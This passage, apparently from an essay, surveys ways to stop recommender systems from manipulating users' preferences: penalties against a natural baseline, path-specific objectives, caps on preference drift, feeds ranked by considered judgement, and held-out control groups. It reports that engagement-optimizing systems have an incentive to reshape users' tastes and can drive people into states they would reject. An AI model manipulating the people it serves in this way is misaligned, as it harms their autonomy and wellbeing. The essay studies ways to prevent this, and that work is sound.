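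The weakest part is the natural path, because random recommendations are themselves an influence. In the simulation, they moved users' tastes away from where the other recommenders pushed them. On a real video platform, a year of random clips might change Iris in ways that nobody would call natural. Ashton and Franklin like the idea of penalizing the wrong kind of shift, but object that this version ignores whether the user welcomes the shift.

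In the exchange under Ammann's essay, one of the method's creators argues that it would stop a system from driving people into states they would have condemned if left alone. The method might prevent some beneficial changes, but the system's effects could not be arbitrarily bad. A 2024 comparison by Carroll and colleagues weakens this defence, because Derek would want to be a poet if left alone, and a system that serves this wish still makes him miserable.

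### Taking away the reason to influence

A different approach leaves users' tastes out of the calculation, so that the system gains nothing by changing them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) illustrates this with a person standing on a narrow path beside a river. An agent can take a long way round for a small reward, or push the person into the river and use the short path. Ordinary training produces an agent that pushes the person into the river.

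Farquhar and colleagues label the person's position "delicate", meaning that the agent must not use it as a means to an end. They train the agent on a version of the problem that holds the person's position fixed, so barging brings no benefit and the agent takes the long way round. If the person has ended up in the river anyway, the agent takes the short path, so it still responds to the person's actual position. In their simulated recommender, users' preferences are delicate but their loyalty to the service is not, so the system is allowed to gain by winning loyalty but not by changing preferences.

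This removes an incentive to manipulate people but doesn't prevent accidental influence. Carroll and colleagues note that systems that can't reason about manipulating people may still influence them in systematically bad ways. Companies could also unintentionally restore the incentive by comparing several such recommenders on live users and keeping the one with the most watch time.

Shortening the planning horizon is a cruder way to achieve the same goal. The conspiracy and clickbait examples showed that it removes some incentives and adds others, which Carroll and colleagues use to explain why researchers had disagreed about this approach. Many deployed recommenders already optimize only one step ahead because it is convenient, so this restraint has been used on real people more than any other. Spotify, Pinterest and Netflix are now moving away from it.

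Companies could also allow systems some influence over preferences but limit it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences, relative to a baseline system. In its example, which is close to Iris's story, a recommender that favours immediate enjoyment shows ever shorter and faster content until people lose patience with anything long. When tastes can't be observed directly, an auditor could compare choices in a fixed situation, for instance by offering Iris the same selection of books and clips every January.

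The right baseline depends on culture and stage of life. A 14-year-old's tastes change quickly with or without an app. A cap can also miss slow drift if auditors reset the baseline each year, because changes just below the limit could continue for decades. Something similar happened with fish stocks, which each generation of scientists measured from its own starting point.

### Rankings based on considered judgement

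Some restraints have reached real users, mostly ones that replace clicks with what people say they want on reflection. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds. Their arrangements resembled the engagement-maximizing order less than random shuffles did, so the engagement ranking tended to place high the items they placed low. Unlike the re-ranked tweets in the experiment by Milli and colleagues, these feeds kept a similar level of exposure to opposing views, which the young adults said they wanted.

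*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes building feeds from interviews about what people wanted to see. Participants preferred the interview-based feed 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time, and had no preference in the rest. Feeds built from a structured form instead of an interview were no better than the baseline.

Considered judgement can also mean a person's broader values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 people saw posts from their own X feeds in two orders, one by engagement and one by a value they held, and said which feed reflected the value more. People could notice this difference without being better off for it. Using posts from the existing feed is realistic, because a company would probably add such a ranking on top of its current system, but it means the engagement model has already chosen which posts can be ranked.

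A much larger trial ran during the 2024 US presidential election. Researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual rankings or to one of five alternatives, which a browser extension applied to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. Hostility between parties fell by an average of 0.03 standard deviations, a small effect for six months of use. Time spent fell by less than half a minute a day on Facebook and Reddit and rose slightly on X, so the companies would have lost little by using the alternatives. But participants reported more negative experiences on social media.

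Some tools leave the ranking alone and let people bind their future selves, as the daily limits in the smartphone experiment did.

All of this works best for guilty pleasures, where reflection and behaviour disagree. If an interviewer asked Iris today what she wanted, she would say more clips. A service could instead record what people hope for when they join and show it to them a year later. Iris could reject her old answer, so it would not bind her as the initial-reward objective does, but she could again compare what she wants now with what she wanted then. None of these studies tried this.

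### Keeping some people off the system

The most direct way to learn how people would have changed without a system is to leave some people without it. The best-known example is Twitter's long-running control group, which kept a chronological feed. Carroll and colleagues cite the research on it as an attempt to approximate the "do nothing" policy. The penalty formula could use a group like this in place of the random recommender, so that "natural" tastes would be those of real people without ranking.

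To provide a baseline for preferences, the company would need to assign new users to the comparison group on their first day and keep them there for years. A person who moves to a chronological feed after ten years of ranking keeps whatever they picked up from it, including the accounts they follow, as the X experiment suggested. Such a comparison can easily fail. In its podcast test, Spotify gave the comparison group the same recommendations as everyone else within weeks. Regulators could require such groups and let outside researchers survey them about what they want as well as how long they stay.

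It is probably too late to run a clean comparison for ranked feeds, because anyone who joins today has friends, newspapers and politicians that have been adapting to ranking for over a decade. AI companions are newer, so a company launching one could still withhold it from a random group of willing applicants, ask all the applicants beforehand what they want from friends and from machines, and ask them again each year.
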